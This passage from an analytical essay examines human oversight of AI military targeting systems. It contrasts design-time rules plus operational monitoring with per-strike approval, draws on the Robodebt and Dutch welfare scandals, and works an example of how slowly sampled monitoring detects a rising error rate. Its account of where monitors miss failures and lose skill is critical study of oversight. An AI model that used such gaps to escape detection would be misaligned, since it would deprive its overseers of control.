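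Every method of choosing targets must also trade missed threats against wrongly identified ones. Santoro wants political and military leaders to settle that balance when they design the system and its rules. During operations, people would watch for unusual patterns and step in if the system as a whole went wrong. Overriding individual decisions would not be the main safeguard. He argues that this is compatible with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve every use of force.

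A RUSI commentary also focuses on decisions made beforehand. It argues that delegating authority in advance protects human deliberation, and that the pace of the Iran campaign had left almost no time for it.

The welfare cases support part of Santoro's view. Robodebt's error was in a rule, so one person with authority over the design could have prevented more harm than thousands of careful officers. The discrimination in the Dutch model was also easier to see in the scorecard than in a single file. Santoro thinks human oversight can work as a backstop in service delivery, because errors there are visible and officials can revisit them. The two schemes suggest he overestimates civilian review, since their errors took years to correct.

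But Robodebt is also a problem for his proposal. The software mostly did what its designers intended, so a monitor looking for drift from expected behaviour would have found little. Somebody else has to test whether the expected behaviour is right. Monitoring would also have missed the school in Minab, a single wrong entry among more than 1,000 targets.

Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has little time and "no more information than the system itself". Those conditions hold for the white van but not for a target that will still be there tomorrow, because an analyst can find out more about it. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each attack, so good average accuracy does not satisfy it for a house where a quick check would have shown the mistake.

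Monitoring also requires the army to find out whether the targets of some strikes were right. Suppose a system makes 100 strikes a day and its share of wrong targets rises from 10 to 30 per cent. If the army finds this out for one strike in 20, it has 20 known cases after four days, with about six errors where it expected two. That would often be enough to raise an alarm, but by then the army has hit about 80 more wrong targets than it expected. If it finds out for only one strike in 100, collecting the same evidence takes 20 days, and the number of extra wrong targets reaches about 400.

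Monitoring would place little burden on a force before an alarm, because nobody has to delay a strike. Most of the burden would come earlier, in realistic testing, and afterwards, in finding out who died. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes how people who only approve lose attention in a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and over time lose the skill they need to supervise the machine. Monitors would face the same problem. A monitor who waits weeks for an anomaly has even less to do than someone approving targets, and would need regular practice on real files to recognise one.
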